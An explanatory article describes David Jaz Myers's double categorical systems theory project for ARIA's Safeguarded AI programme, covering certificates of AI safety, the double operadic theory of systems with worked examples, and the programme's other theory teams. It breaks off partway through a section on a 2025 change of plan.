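# David Jaz Myers's Project on Double Categorical Systems Theory for ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

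## The programme, the grant and the mathematics behind it, to the end of 2024

Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI is a research project in applied mathematics led by the mathematician David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, chose it in 2024 for its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its aim is to develop a mathematical language in which people can describe a complicated system, such as a power grid, piece by piece, and then prove that an AI system acting inside it will keep within agreed limits. The project uses double categorical systems theory (DCST), which Myers had been working on since at least 2020.

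### A model, a specification and a certificate

David "davidad" Dalrymple directed the programme when ARIA chose the project. Dalrymple (2024) began the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, by criticising the usual ways of testing AI. In an evaluation, testers give a model a finite set of questions and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Either method can reveal a problem, but finding none gives little assurance about prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition in an infinite family and quantifies the remaining risk.

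The plan starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system will act. It consists of a state space (all the ways the modelled part of the world could be) and a dynamics (a rule that links its states over time). Domain experts write the model with AI assistants. The rule may involve chance, with known probabilities, and it may also involve ignorance, where the modellers list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

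The same people then write a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. It covers events in the environment as well as the AI system's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that a controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

Once they have these two documents, developers train a controller, which is a neural network or a larger program containing one. A second AI system searches for a proof that the controller, combined with the world model, meets the specification. If it finds one, it produces a certificate, a mathematical object detailed enough for a very simple program to confirm the result. A typical certificate would support a claim of the form "if A holds at time t₀, the probability of B at time t₁ lies in this range". After deployment, operators watch for data that do not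 fit the world model, and a more cautious backup controller is available for situations in which the main one cannot pass the check.

The AI system that looks for the proof can be opaque, because only the small checker has to be trusted. ARIA's *Clarification questions*, a page of answers to applicants, acknowledges one limitation of this arrangement, which is that the AI may fail to find a proof even where the property is true. A second limitation seems more serious. A certificate is a proof about the world model, so if the model leaves out something that matters, the controller may still do harm even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple's remedies were human audit of the model and monitoring during use, both of which depend on a modelling language that people can read and a machine can check.

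Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, judged that current tools for "digital twins", such as Modelica, could not adequately express probabilistic models of real systems or keep track of their versions, let alone hold proofs about neural controllers. A new language would also have to join models from different fields, so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand in a model of the power grid. Dalrymple looked to category theory for a solution.

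### Categories, functors and double categories

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B composes with an arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Sets and functions form the standard example, but arrows need not be functions. In *Categorical systems theory* (2021), an introductory post from the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, one arrow is a circuit with three loose wires on its left and two on its right. It composes with any circuit that has two loose wires on its left. The objects in this category are interfaces, the parts of a system through which it and other systems affect each other.

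A functor R translates one category into another, preserving identities and composition, so that R(g∘f) = R(g)∘R(f). One such functor sends each circuit to the relation it imposes between the voltages and currents at its terminals. Because R preserves composition, an engineer can work out the relation for each component and compose the results without analysing the whole circuit afresh. Methods that derive facts about a whole from facts about its parts and their connections are called compositional.

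Many categories also have a parallel product, which mathematicians call a monoidal product. It sets two things side by side without letting them interact. For sets, it can be the ordinary product, whose elements are pairs. Two unconnected machines then have a joint state (s, t), where s is the state of the first and t the state of the second. To wire two machines together, modellers first take their parallel product and then add the connections.

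Systems theory also needs to describe both how modellers join systems together and how they compare them, for instance when a rough model stands in for a detailed one. A double category can represent both. It has one kind of object, two kinds of arrow, called tight and loose, and squares. Each square has tight arrows on one pair of opposite sides and loose arrows on the other, and it expresses some compatibility among the four. Tight arrows compose with tight arrows, loose arrows compose with loose arrows, and squares paste together along their edges in both directions. Paré's *Double Categories* (2018) lists deterministic and stochastic processes among the pairs of arrows that fit this pattern.

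Topos Institute's *Why double categories?* (2024) works through the easiest example, in which the objects are sets, the tight arrows are functions and the loose arrows are relations. A relation R from X to Y is a collection of pairs (x, y). Suppose S is a relation from X′ to Y′, and f: X → X′ and g: Y → Y′ are functions. There is exactly one square with sides R, S, f and g if R(x, y) implies S(f(x), g(y)) for every x and y, and none otherwise.

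Two small sets are enough to see what the condition does. Let A = {cool, warm, hot} be the states of a machine and B = {safe, unsafe} a cruder description of it. The function f sends cool and warm to safe, and hot to unsafe. Let R contain the steps that the machine can take in a minute, and S the steps that the crude description allows:

R = {(cool, cool), (cool, warm), (warm, cool), (hot, warm)}

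S = {(safe, safe), (unsafe, safe)}

```
A ---R---> A
|          |
f          f
|          |
v          v
B ---S---> B
```

A square exists if applying f to both halves of each pair in R always gives a pair in S. The first three pairs become (safe, safe) and the fourth becomes (unsafe, safe). Both are in S, so the square exists. S has no pair that leads from safe to unsafe, so one can tell from the two-state description alone that no step of the real machine leads from cool or warm to hot. Pasting copies of the square side by side extends this conclusion to any number of steps. If (warm, hot) were added to R, the square would no longer exist, because the image of that pair, (safe, unsafe), is not in S.

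The square guarantees only that the rough model includes every step the machine can take. If S had contained (safe, unsafe) from the start, the square would still exist, and the model would show a danger that the machine does not have. When safety is at issue, one wants a model that can raise false alarms in this way but cannot miss a real step.

### What Myers had shown before the grant

Myers, then at Johns Hopkins University, extended this pattern from relations to machines that take inputs and give outputs. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers 2020, published in a proceedings volume in 2021) defines an open dynamical system by a space of states, a space of outputs, a collection of inputs, and two maps. The readout map extracts the output from the current state. The update map takes a state and an input and gives the resulting change. For a machine that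 moves in steps, the change is the next state. For a Markov decision process, it is a probability distribution over next states, and for a differential equation, it is a rate of change. Myers called the choice among such options a "doctrine" and proved results for all doctrines at once.

The paper's running example concerns rabbits and foxes. Rabbits r breed at rate α and predators eat them at rate β. Foxes f breed at rate γ and die at rate δ:

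dr/dt = αr − βr

df/dt = γf − δf

The parameters are the inputs and the populations are the outputs. To join the systems, let the number of foxes set the rate at which rabbits die and the number of rabbits set the rate at which foxes breed, so that β = cf and γ = br for some constants b and c. (Myers wrote d for b.) The result is the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model:

dr/dt = αr − cfr

df/dt = brf − δf

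A mathematical structure called a lens describes this sort of plugging in. One half of a lens turns the outputs of the inner systems into the outputs of the whole. The other half uses the inputs of the whole and the outputs of the inner systems to produce the inputs for each inner system. Lenses are the loose arrows in the vocabulary above, the ones that join systems.

The tight arrows are maps of systems, which carry the states, inputs and outputs of one system to those of another while respecting the dynamics. For example, the system ds/dt = 1 is in effect a clock. A map from the clock into the rabbit–fox model assigns a pair of populations to each moment, consistently with the equations, so it is a solution of the model. Similarly, a map from a system with a single unchanging state picks out a steady state. Questions about how a system behaves thus become questions about the maps into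 it from simple test systems.

Myers's main theorem connects the two kinds of arrow. For every kind of behaviour that arises from a test system whose whole state is visible, solving the components in terms of their parameters and then substituting gives the same answer as substituting first and then solving.

The steady states of the rabbit–fox model can be found from those of its two parts. Rabbits alone hold steady when r = 0 or α = β, and foxes alone when f = 0 or γ = δ. The combined model sets β = cf and γ = br, with all the constants positive. If r = 0, then γ = 0, which cannot equal δ, so f must be 0. If α = β, then f = α/c, which is not 0, so γ must equal δ and r = δ/b. The combined model therefore has two steady states, (0, 0) and (δ/b, α/c). Setting the two Lotka–Volterra equations to zero directly gives the same pair.

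This saves no work for two equations, but it might for a large system with many copies of the same part. Myers suggested using the theorem to speed up numerical approximation in such cases, but left testing this to later research. The theorem generalised a 2015 result by David Spivak, who had shown that the steady states of coupled machines combine by matrix multiplication.

Myers then expanded the approach into a book manuscript, *Categorical Systems Theory*, whose draft of September 2023 Dalrymple cited. The same ideas appear in brief in a set of slides. There Myers, in *Doctrines of Dynamical Systems*, defined a doctrine informally as a set of answers to six questions:

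1. What is a system?
2. What is its interface?
3. How can interfaces connect?
4. How do systems compose through those connections?
5. What is a map between systems?
6. When do maps compose along the same connections?

The slides also sort the ways of composing systems into three groups. In the first, systems set each other's parameters, as the rabbits and foxes do. In the second, systems share variables. In the third, diagrams such as Petri nets, which show how processes consume and produce resources, connect at exposed ports.

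### Why the programme's director was interested

Dalrymple wanted one language that could express differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and many other formalisms, and Myers's doctrines offered a way to do this without forcing every model into a single format. In the thesis, Dalrymple asked for models within "a compositional 'doctrine of dynamical systems' with flexible composition patterns" and cited Myers's draft. Dalrymple referred to Myers's work again in the appendix of open questions, which asked for a doctrine of stochastic hybrid systems, which combine chance, continuous change and sudden switches. One question from an early workshop was whether a Grothendieck construction, which assembles a family of structures into one, could combine safety proofs for components into a safety proof for the whole. Myers had used a version of that construction in the 2020 paper.

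Two meetings in March 2024 brought the connection closer. At ARIA's discussion in Birmingham on 4 and 5 March, Dalrymple reported an emerging consensus that systems and specifications should form two double categories, both interpreted in something like spans. A span is a generalised relation in which two things can be related in several different ways. A system's trajectories form a span, since many of them may lead from the same start to the same finish. On this view, a system meets its specification when a suitable map exists from its span to the specification's, and certificates are ultimately such maps. Dalrymple compared the hoped-for language to the algebra of relations, on which Edgar Codd founded modern databases in 1970.

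The other meeting, from 6 to 8 March, brought members of the Topos Institute to Oxford's computer science department. LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024) lists hybrid systems and the combination of probability with nondeterminism as open research topics. Owen Lynch, one of the organisers, wrote in a retrospective on the same site that the theory had a good account of behaviours as maps from test systems, but that nobody knew how to extend it to the behaviour of a Markov chain. A group at the meeting came up with a definition, which Lynch hoped might become a paper.

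Myers's definition of a system already covered Markov decision processes, but the main theorem concerned exact solutions, whereas Dalrymple's specifications were about probabilities. In early 2024 Myers could offer ARIA a promising way to organise models, but much of the theory of safety still had to be built on it.

### The 2024 call

On 11 April 2024, ARIA opened its call for proposals on theory, which the programme called Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1), with a deadline of 28 May. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), explains that theory came before the software, machine learning and applications because most of the programme depended on whether the theory made progress. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million in total for the first year, with no set limit for a single project. It expected to make 10 to 16 awards and eventually took on 22 projects.

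The first phase was to run until September 2025. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025 on a second phase, which would last until September 2026 and had an estimated budget of £1.9 million. All the teams were to jointly produce one dissertation-length document defining the languages for models, specifications, controllers and certificates. During the first phase, ARIA would pick a lead author from the teams to deliver the document in the second.

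ARIA wanted each team to take on a subproblem that was plausibly critical to the whole, and it listed many features it wanted in the eventual result. Models should combine by switching between modes, running in parallel with compatible interfaces, and feeding outputs into inputs. The language could also support proofs that one model simulates, coarsens or approximates another. These requests for ways to combine and compare models correspond closely to the two kinds of arrow in Myers's double categories, although the 2020 paper does not cover approximation within a measured error. ARIA also intended to judge teams partly by whether other teams used their results, and it required open licences for everything.

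### The project's aims and its team

ARIA summarised Myers's project in two sentences on the page of its *Safeguarded AI* site that introduces the TA1.1 teams. Those two sentences contain five separate undertakings.

The first is to use DCST to help stakeholders, domain experts and "computer aides" design an explainable and auditable model of the environment in which an autonomous AI system will operate. This is the world model in Dalrymple's plan, and auditing matters because the plan relies so heavily on it. DCST is relevant because it lets different groups write separate components with agreed interfaces.

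Formal verification of the system's safety and reliability comes next. It was entirely new to the framework, since the 2020 paper contains no specifications or certificates.

The third and most specific undertaking is to study how to verify "model-surrogacy" for hybrid discrete-continuous systems. A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers use in place of a detailed one, usually because the detailed one is too slow or too complicated to analyse. A hybrid system combines smooth change with jumps, as in a heated room where the temperature drifts and the thermostat switches on and off. A safety proof about the surrogate is useful only if it also holds for the detailed model, which requires a link between the two like the function f in the hot machine example. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) later named refinement, coarse-graining and bisimulation (a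 step-by-step match in both directions) as the comparisons that surrogacy requires. It also noted that many earlier theories covered how systems are joined but left out these comparisons.

The team also undertook to develop serialisable data formats, which let one program save a model to a file and another load it and work on it. Participants in the Oxford meeting had discussed the same need under the heading "models as data". They wanted version control that reports changes to the model itself, so that scientists need not read line-by-line differences in a machine-written file.

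Finally, Myers's team was to prepare DCST for adoption across the programme. In 2024 outsiders would have had to learn it from an extended abstract, an unfinished book and talks, and some of its foundations were still missing. Lynch recalled Myers saying at the Oxford meeting that he had for years wanted a good definition of a "double operad", the structure that would govern how systems and their maps compose together. That need led to the double operadic theory of systems, which Libkind and Myers published in 2025.

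ARIA lists four people besides Myers: Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch and David Spivak of Topos Research UK, and James Fairbanks of the University of Florida. Several of them had already contributed to the ideas in the proposal. Myers uses a generalised form of lens due to Spivak. Lynch and Fairbanks had written with Evan Patterson on categorical data structures for scientific computing, and Dalrymple's thesis cites that work in its first open question.

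Topos Research UK was new. According to Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, Libkind, Myers and Lynch wrote the proposal while at the Topos Institute in Berkeley and, after ARIA funded it, began moving to Britain to work at a second branch of the institute with Tim Hosgood, Xiaoyan Li and others. The branch's address is in Oxford. It was registered as a charity in England and Wales on 26 January 2026 (OpenCharities, *Topos Research UK*), for education and research in mathematics, computer science, and science and technology studies.

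## The double operadic theory of systems, 2025

In May 2025 Libkind and Myers released the ARIA-funded paper that set out the new foundations. Category theorists already had two well-developed ways to build large systems from small ones, and the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) combines them.

### What earlier theories left out

One of the older approaches uses operads. An operad resembles a category, but its arrows can have several inputs. Here its objects are interfaces, and an arrow from I₁, …, Iₙ to J is a wiring pattern, a way of connecting n systems with those interfaces into one system with interface J. An algebra for the operad supplies the systems. It assigns to each interface I the set S(I) of systems that have it, and to each pattern w a function

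S(w): S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

that takes the parts and returns the whole. An engineer can therefore keep a pattern and replace the parts. But S(I) is only a set, so the algebra cannot express the fact that one system simulates another. John Baez and colleagues replaced the sets with categories in 2017, which allowed maps between systems, but only if the systems had the same interface. A trajectory is a map from a clock into a machine, and a clock rarely has the same interface as the machine.

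The other approach treats each system as an arrow from an input interface to an output interface in a category with a parallel product. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis replaced the category with a double category, so that maps between systems can also change their interfaces. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) continues this work. Its diagrams of systems are loose arrows in one double category, and a double functor maps them to their meanings in another.

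Libkind and Myers objected that Courser's approach assumes every interface divides cleanly into input and output, and that it hides the wiring pattern, because systems can only sit side by side or join end to end. Modellers then tend to design an interface for one particular join. In a published example, one place in a Petri net carries two labels, 4 and 5, just so that it can attach to two places in a neighbouring net. With separate wiring patterns, the place could have a single port and the pattern could connect it to both neighbours. This objection is more about good modelling practice than about what the mathematics can express, since Libkind and Myers also show how to convert double categories of this kind into their own form.

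### The definition

DOTS keeps wiring patterns as separate things that act on systems, and it adds maps at every level.

| Ingredient | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | object | the part of a system that others can affect or observe |
| Interaction | loose arrow between interfaces | a way of wiring systems with the first interface into one with the second |
| Interface map | tight arrow | a translation of one interface into another |
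| Interaction map | square | a proof that two interface maps are compatible with two interactions |
| System | loose arrow from a placeholder • to an interface | a model with that interface |
| System map | square between two systems | a comparison, such as a simulation or a trajectory |

The rule for combining them is easiest to see in a diagram:

```
• ---system---> I ---interaction---> J
|               |                    |
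|  system map   |  interaction map   |
v               v                    v
• ---system---> I' --interaction---> J'
```

The top row composes to a system with interface J, and the bottom row to one with interface J′. Pasting the squares together gives a map between these two systems. So if a rough model can stand in for each part, and the interface maps are compatible with the wiring, the wired-up rough models can stand in for the whole.

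Libkind and Myers call a collection of this kind a module of systems, or formally a "symmetric monoidal loose right module". In algebra, a module over a ring is a collection of elements that members of the ring can multiply, much as numbers multiply vectors. Here the elements are systems, and interactions take the place of the ring's members. Applying one interaction and then another gives the same system, up to isomorphism, as applying their composite.

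"Right" means that interactions attach only at the right-hand end of a system, where its interface is. The left-hand end is just a placeholder, so a system does not need separate input and output ends.

"Loose" means that the action is by loose arrows, which compose associatively only up to isomorphism. Joining three machines in two different orders may give states of the form ((s, t), u) or (s, (t, u)), which carry the same information but are not equal. Myers's 2020 paper had not handled this properly. Lambert, Myers and Patterson write in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026) that its examples relied on double categories that were only "supposedly strict". They credit DOTS with resolving the problem and offer another remedy, a new kind of functor that turns tight arrows into loose ones and loose arrows into tight ones.

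"Symmetric monoidal" means that systems, interfaces and their maps can be combined in a parallel product, and that the order in which they are combined does not matter, up to isomorphism. An interaction has only one inner interface, so it acts on the parallel product of the parts. This replaces the many-input arrows of an operad.

The formal definition expresses all of this as a labelling. It uses a small double category with two objects, 0 and 1, and one loose arrow from 0 to 1 besides the identities. A module is a double category with a double functor into this small one. Interfaces and interactions lie over 1, systems lie over the arrow from 0 to 1, and only the placeholder lies over 0. Composing the arrow from 0 to 1 with the identity on 1 gives the same arrow, so composing a system with an interaction always gives a system.

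### A room and a thermostat

A deterministic Moore machine consists of sets of states S, inputs I and outputs O, with a readout function r: S → O and an update function u: I × S → S. For example, a room and its thermostat can each be modelled as a Moore machine that outputs its whole state.

| Machine | States | Inputs | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | cold, warm | on, off | warm if the input is on, cold if it is off |
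| Thermostat | on, off | cold, warm | on if the input is cold, off if it is warm |

The interaction feeds each machine's output into the other. If both update simultaneously, the combined system runs through four states and repeats:

(cold, on) → (warm, on) → (warm, off) → (cold, off) → (cold, on)

Each machine has a steady state under constant input. The room stays warm if its input is always on and cold if it is always off. The thermostat stays on if it always reads cold and off if it always reads warm. But the combined system has no steady state, because a warm room turns the thermostat off, which cools the room, and a cold room turns the thermostat on, which warms the room.

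A map of systems can describe the cycle. Take a clock with states 0, 1, 2 and 3 that moves forward by one at each tick and returns from 3 to 0. It displays its state and has only one possible input. In general, a map between two Moore machines consists of an interface map and a function s from the states of the first to those of the second. The interface map has one part h that translates outputs and another part k that translates an input, given the current output. For every state x and input i they must satisfy

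r₂(s(x)) = h(r₁(x))

s(u₁(i, x)) = u₂(k(i, r₁(x)), s(x))

The first equation requires the outputs to correspond. Under the second, running the first machine for one step and then translating gives the same state as translating first and then running the second machine. Sending 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states of the cycle, in order, satisfies both. This clock has three other maps into the combined system, one for each of the other starting points. A clock with only one state has no map into the combined system, because such a map would pick out a steady state and the system has none.

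The example also shows how maps compose along an interaction. One map from the four-tick clock into the room gives the temperatures cold, warm, warm, cold, with inputs on, on, off, off. Another, from the same clock into the thermostat, gives the states on, on, off, off, with inputs cold, warm, warm, cold. At every tick, each machine's input equals the other's output. This is the condition for the interaction map to exist, so the two trajectories combine into one trajectory of the whole system. The room staying warm and the thermostat staying off are also valid trajectories on their own, but they do not combine, because the room's input is on while the thermostat's output is off.

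Libkind and Myers give an example of a system whose interface does not reveal its full state. They wire two modulo-2 counters together so that the output of one drives the other, which produces a modulo-4 counter. If the combined counter displays only whether the count is odd or even, two different trajectories produce the same alternating output. A specification about the count would have to refer to states as well as the interface.

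This kind of clock is of little use for random systems, because a map from it exists only if every step on the trajectory is certain. Lynch had described this problem after the 2024 Oxford meeting. Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, solved it with a clock that generates a growing stream of random seeds. Suppose the heater in the room has a 50% chance of failing on each tick, and the room is cold on the tick after a failure. The clock's state after n ticks could be a list of n fair coin flips. With the input always on, a map from this clock sends each list to a temperature, say warm if the last flip was heads and cold if tails. The map then describes the whole random process rather than a single run. To make the theorem work, Lynch and colleagues allowed randomness in the systems but not in the interactions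 or interface maps. They also found a clock for non-deterministic machines, which have several possible next states without probabilities.

### Recipes for modules

Checking the laws of a module separately for every formalism would be tedious. Libkind and Myers therefore provide doctrines, which are general recipes that turn a small amount of data into a whole module. (Myers had used the word differently before. What the 2020 paper called a doctrine is now a "tangency", and a set of answers to the six questions listed earlier is now a "systems theory".)

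In the port-plugging doctrine, systems are diagrams that modellers glue together at exposed points. An open Petri net, for example, has a set of species, a set of transitions that consume and produce them, and a set of ports, each attached to a species. One net might describe infection, S + I → 2I, where S stands for susceptible and I for infected people. Another might describe recovery, I → R. Gluing them at I gives the standard SIR model of an epidemic. A system map can merge S and R, so that people who recover can catch the disease again. Another map embeds the SIR model in a larger one that includes deaths. Circuit diagrams and stock-flow diagrams also fit this doctrine.

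The variable-sharing doctrine follows the control theorist Jan Willems, who described a system by the set of behaviours it allows. To combine two systems, one keeps the pairs of behaviours that agree on the shared variables. The doctrine also covers versions of Hamiltonian and Lagrangian mechanics.

The doctrine of generalised Moore machines covers systems that set each other's inputs. It keeps Myers's 2020 definition of a system, including the choice of what counts as a change. Its systems include differential equations with parameters and partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations that may reveal only part of the state. Libkind and Myers also define a separate doctrine for differential equations that works in many abstract settings for calculus.

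The 2025 version adds the parallel product that Myers's earlier definition lacked. For Markov decision processes, this product multiplies the probabilities, so the random events in two unconnected parts are independent at each step. So if a storm can bring down two power lines at once, the modeller has to include the storm as a third system connected to both, or the model will underestimate the risk of a double failure.

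Doctrines also translate one kind of model into another while respecting how systems are wired together. Euler's method, which replaces a differential equation with a sequence of small steps, is one such translation. Coupling two equations and then applying the method gives the same result as applying it to each and then coupling them. But this property does not bound the error Euler's method introduces, so it does not by itself make the stepped model a safe substitute for the original. Another translation replaces each probability distribution with its support, roughly the set of outcomes it allows. The resulting model can show that an accident is impossible but not that its probability is below one in a million.

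Libkind and Myers give doctrines for stepwise and continuous systems, but not for the hybrid systems in ARIA's summary of the project. They also chose a minimal definition of a doctrine and did not study a general theory of how doctrines relate. Such a theory could help with Dalrymple's example of joining an epidemic model to a model of a power grid, if the epidemic model were a Petri net and the grid model a set of differential equations.

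### Wiring diagrams as free interactions

A doctrine often produces more general interactions than a modeller wants. For example, two Petri nets could be joined along any smaller net, including its transitions. A lens between Moore machines can perform arbitrary calculations on the signals it passes, whereas plain wires should only carry them. Libkind and Myers observed that wiring diagrams are the free interactions of a doctrine, meaning those that can be built from a set of wire types using only the operations the doctrine requires.

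For simple Moore machines, the required operations are those of products. If X is the only type of wire, these operations produce maps from Xᵐ to Xⁿ that only copy, discard or reorder signals. A lens made of such maps is therefore exactly a directed wiring diagram, in which each output of the whole comes from an output of some part, and each input of a part comes from either an output of some part or an input of the whole. The thermostat's wiring is an example with two types of wire, one for temperatures and one for commands. Adding a single operation from X to X gives diagrams whose wires can have delays.

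For port-plugging, the same procedure gives a pair of functions between finite sets:

M → J ← N

Here M is the set of ports on the parts, N is the set of ports on the whole, and J is a set of junctions. The functions map each port to the junction it connects to. This is an undirected wiring diagram, and the variable-sharing doctrine yields the same diagrams. To use them with Petri nets, the modeller defines a wire as a net with one species and no transitions. Nets can then join only at species, as the infection and recovery nets did.

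### The companion papers

Myers presented DOTS alongside three companion projects in his CT2025 conference slides, *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*. The working titles of all three projects differ from the titles of the corresponding papers.

"Loose Bimodules and their Construction", with Jason Brown, Kevin Carlson and Libkind, became *Comparing loose bimodules and double barrels using pseudo-models of enhanced sketches* (Brown, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The DOTS paper had only sketched parts of this theory and deferred the full proofs. Brown and colleagues proved that the short definition by labelling is equivalent to the longer one that spells out the action and its laws. They also treated restriction, the operation that DOTS uses to build its examples.

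*Classifying strict discrete opfibrations with lax morphisms* (Capucci and Myers, 2025) came out of Myers's project with Matteo Capucci on "discrete opfibration classifiers", universal objects that generalise the category of sets. The paper helps to explain why behaviours combine as spans, by matching the parts they share. Capucci and Myers acknowledge that a 2022 result by Seerp Roald Koudenburg likely subsumes theirs, though they consider their own approach more elementary.

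In the slides, Myers notes that the passage from systems to behaviours may be "lax", meaning that matching behaviours of the parts always give a behaviour of the whole, but the whole may have others. Checking only the behaviours assembled from the parts could then miss a dangerous one. Myers's 2020 theorem rules out these extra behaviours for test systems whose entire state is visible, such as the clocks above, but not for every test system.

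The project with José Siqueira concerned specifications, and *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* (2025) matches its main theorem. A regular hyperdoctrine is a logic with "and", equality and "there exists". If one component must satisfy P(x, y) and another Q(y, z), hiding the shared variable y gives the combined specification "there exists a y such that P(x, y) and Q(y, z)". Specifications therefore compose by sharing variables, as Willems's systems do. Libkind and Myers show that specifications form a module of their own.

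### Double operads and distributed time

Despite its name, the DOTS paper works with modules instead of algebras for double operads. This substitution is well understood for ordinary categories, but the two notions differ more for double categories. Libkind and Myers only conjecture that they are equivalent under certain conditions, including that the maps between theories preserve composition up to isomorphism. They leave the comparison to later work but say their constructions are enough to give algebras for double operads, so the examples above do not depend on the conjecture.

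The difference may matter in practice. In *On composing morphisms of directed wiring diagrams*, a March 2026 thread on an online forum for category theorists, Chaudhuri (2026) asked whether DOTS could compose maps of systems along maps of interfaces. Evan Patterson believed it could. David Corfield added that the theory's developers were finding that modules work well when all parts share a global clock, whereas algebras for double operads work well when time is distributed and one must specify clocks for the parts and combine them to form new ones. Corfield's report was second-hand and informal, and he gave no theorem or example.

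The example of the room and thermostat suggests why distributed time needs more structure. If the two machines update at different times, they still pass through the same four states in the same order, but how long they spend in each depends on both schedules. A thermostat that checks the temperature every ten minutes may leave the heating on long after the room is warm. The four-tick clock no longer describes the system, and a specification that limits how long the heating stays on would need a clock built from those of the two machines.

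## The other theory teams and the programme's change of course, 2024 to 2026

Myers's team was one of 22 that ARIA funded under TA1.1. Most of the others already had their own mathematics for describing systems, uncertainty or proofs, and the original plan was to combine all of it in one document.

### What the teams supplied

Matteo Capucci's project was the closest to Myers's. Capucci, an independent researcher, used DCST as a guide for classifying the logics people use to reason about complex systems, so that specifications written in different logics could be used together.

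Four teams worked mainly on probability. Sam Staton's group at Oxford studied imprecise probability, which gives bounds on the chance of an event when the exact figure is unknown. Fabio Zanasi at University College London wanted complete axioms for string diagrams of random processes, in which boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. Paweł Sobociński's team in Tallinn planned to combine such diagrams with first-order logic to make a graphical specification language. Ohad Kammar's team in Edinburgh worked with quasi-Borel spaces, a setting for probability in which random functions are as easy to handle as random numbers. ARIA expected Kammar either to embed other teams' formalisms in quasi-Borel spaces or to embed quasi-Borel spaces in theirs, so DOTS was not the only candidate for a shared framework.

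Alessandro Abate at Oxford trained neural networks to find certificates, and hoped to go beyond a single model and a single fixed specification. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham developed certificates for stochastic systems. Radu Calinescu at York was building a framework for assembling stochastic world models from parts and checking them, using expert knowledge and data.

Amar Hadzihasanovic in Tallinn studied Petri nets that switch between modes. Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford added probabilities to session types, which specify the messages that each participant in a protocol may send and receive. Alex Kavvos at Bristol began with logics that keep evidence for each change of state. By November 2025 ARIA had retitled Kavvos's project "Event Structures as World Models". An event structure records which events must come before others and which exclude each other.

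Two teams worked on programming languages. Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, of the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, were designing one in which programmers can write functors and other categorical constructions directly as code. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at Kent wanted a type checker that could enforce limits on the resources used by a program that makes random choices.

The remaining eight projects covered a wide range:

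- Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey: a logic linking specifications of neural networks to those of physical systems
- Vanessa Kosoy: learning from partly specified hypotheses
- David Corfield: philosophical questions about inference and causality
- Filippo Bonchi: ways to measure how far apart two systems' behaviours are
- Alexandra Silva: reasoning about randomised programs that run at the same time
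- Stefano Gogioso: faster calculations for verifying neural networks
- Fernando Rosas: choosing the right level of detail for a world model
- Nicola Gambino: profunctors, which generalise relations from sets to categories

Several people belonged to more than one team. Owen Lynch worked with both Myers and Staton, and Capucci with Komendantskaya and Atkey.

### What it would take for DOTS to host them

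Bringing a formalism into DOTS requires defining its interfaces, interactions, systems and maps, and then proving that the maps compose along the interactions. Libkind and Myers had already done this for ordinary Petri nets, but other formalisms need new mathematics.

A Petri net with modes could model a hospital that opens an overflow ward during an epidemic. In its normal mode, the net has no place for that ward. A staffing model might connect to the ward's port during the epidemic, but when the ward closes, the port disappears and the staffing model has nothing to connect to. Each mode is an open Petri net, but the port-plugging doctrine has no rule for switching between modes. One solution would be to record in each interface which ports exist in which modes, and to allow only interactions that make sense in every mode. The maps would then have to respect the switches as well as the nets.

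Imprecise probability is easy to add to a single machine. Myers's generalised Moore machines let the modeller choose what counts as a change, and here it could be a set of probability distributions over the next state. Running two machines in parallel is harder. Suppose one tosses a fair coin while the other picks heads or tails in a way that nobody can predict. They match with probability exactly 1/2 if the pick cannot depend on the toss, but with any probability from 0 to 1 if it can. Working through the machines one after the other gives 1/2 when the pick comes first and the full range when the toss comes first. But a parallel product must not depend on the order, so the theory needs a rule for what the unknown choice may depend on, and a safety bound could change completely with that rule.

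Giacobbe's certificates are supermartingales, which assign a non-negative number V to each state so that the average value of V after the next step is never higher than its current value. Suppose a tank's level goes up or down by one unit each minute with equal probability, and stops changing if it reaches 0 (empty) or 10 (overflow). Let V be the level divided by 10. If the tank starts at level 2, V starts at 0.2, and it is 1 at overflow. The average of V stays the same at each step, so the tank overflows with probability at most 0.2. If the level is more likely to fall than to rise, the average of V goes down and the bound still holds.

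Treating a certificate like V as a map from the tank to a simpler system, whose states are numbers, requires a looser notion of map than the one DOTS uses for Moore machines. Those maps must satisfy exact equations, but V satisfies only an inequality between averages. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, suggests a similar treatment of Lyapunov functions, quantities that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. He describes them as maps into very simple stable systems, such as dy/dt = 0.

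John Baez, a mathematician whose work on open systems helped to inspire DOTS, reported that Myers was supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms. He called this "a huge job" in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, and the examples above suggest why. ARIA describes Myers's project more modestly, as preparing DCST for wider adoption in the programme.

### The change of plan in late 2025

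The original programme had a separate machine-learning area, then called TA2. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop AI systems that could use the theorists' languages and find proofs. It had already planned to pay up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

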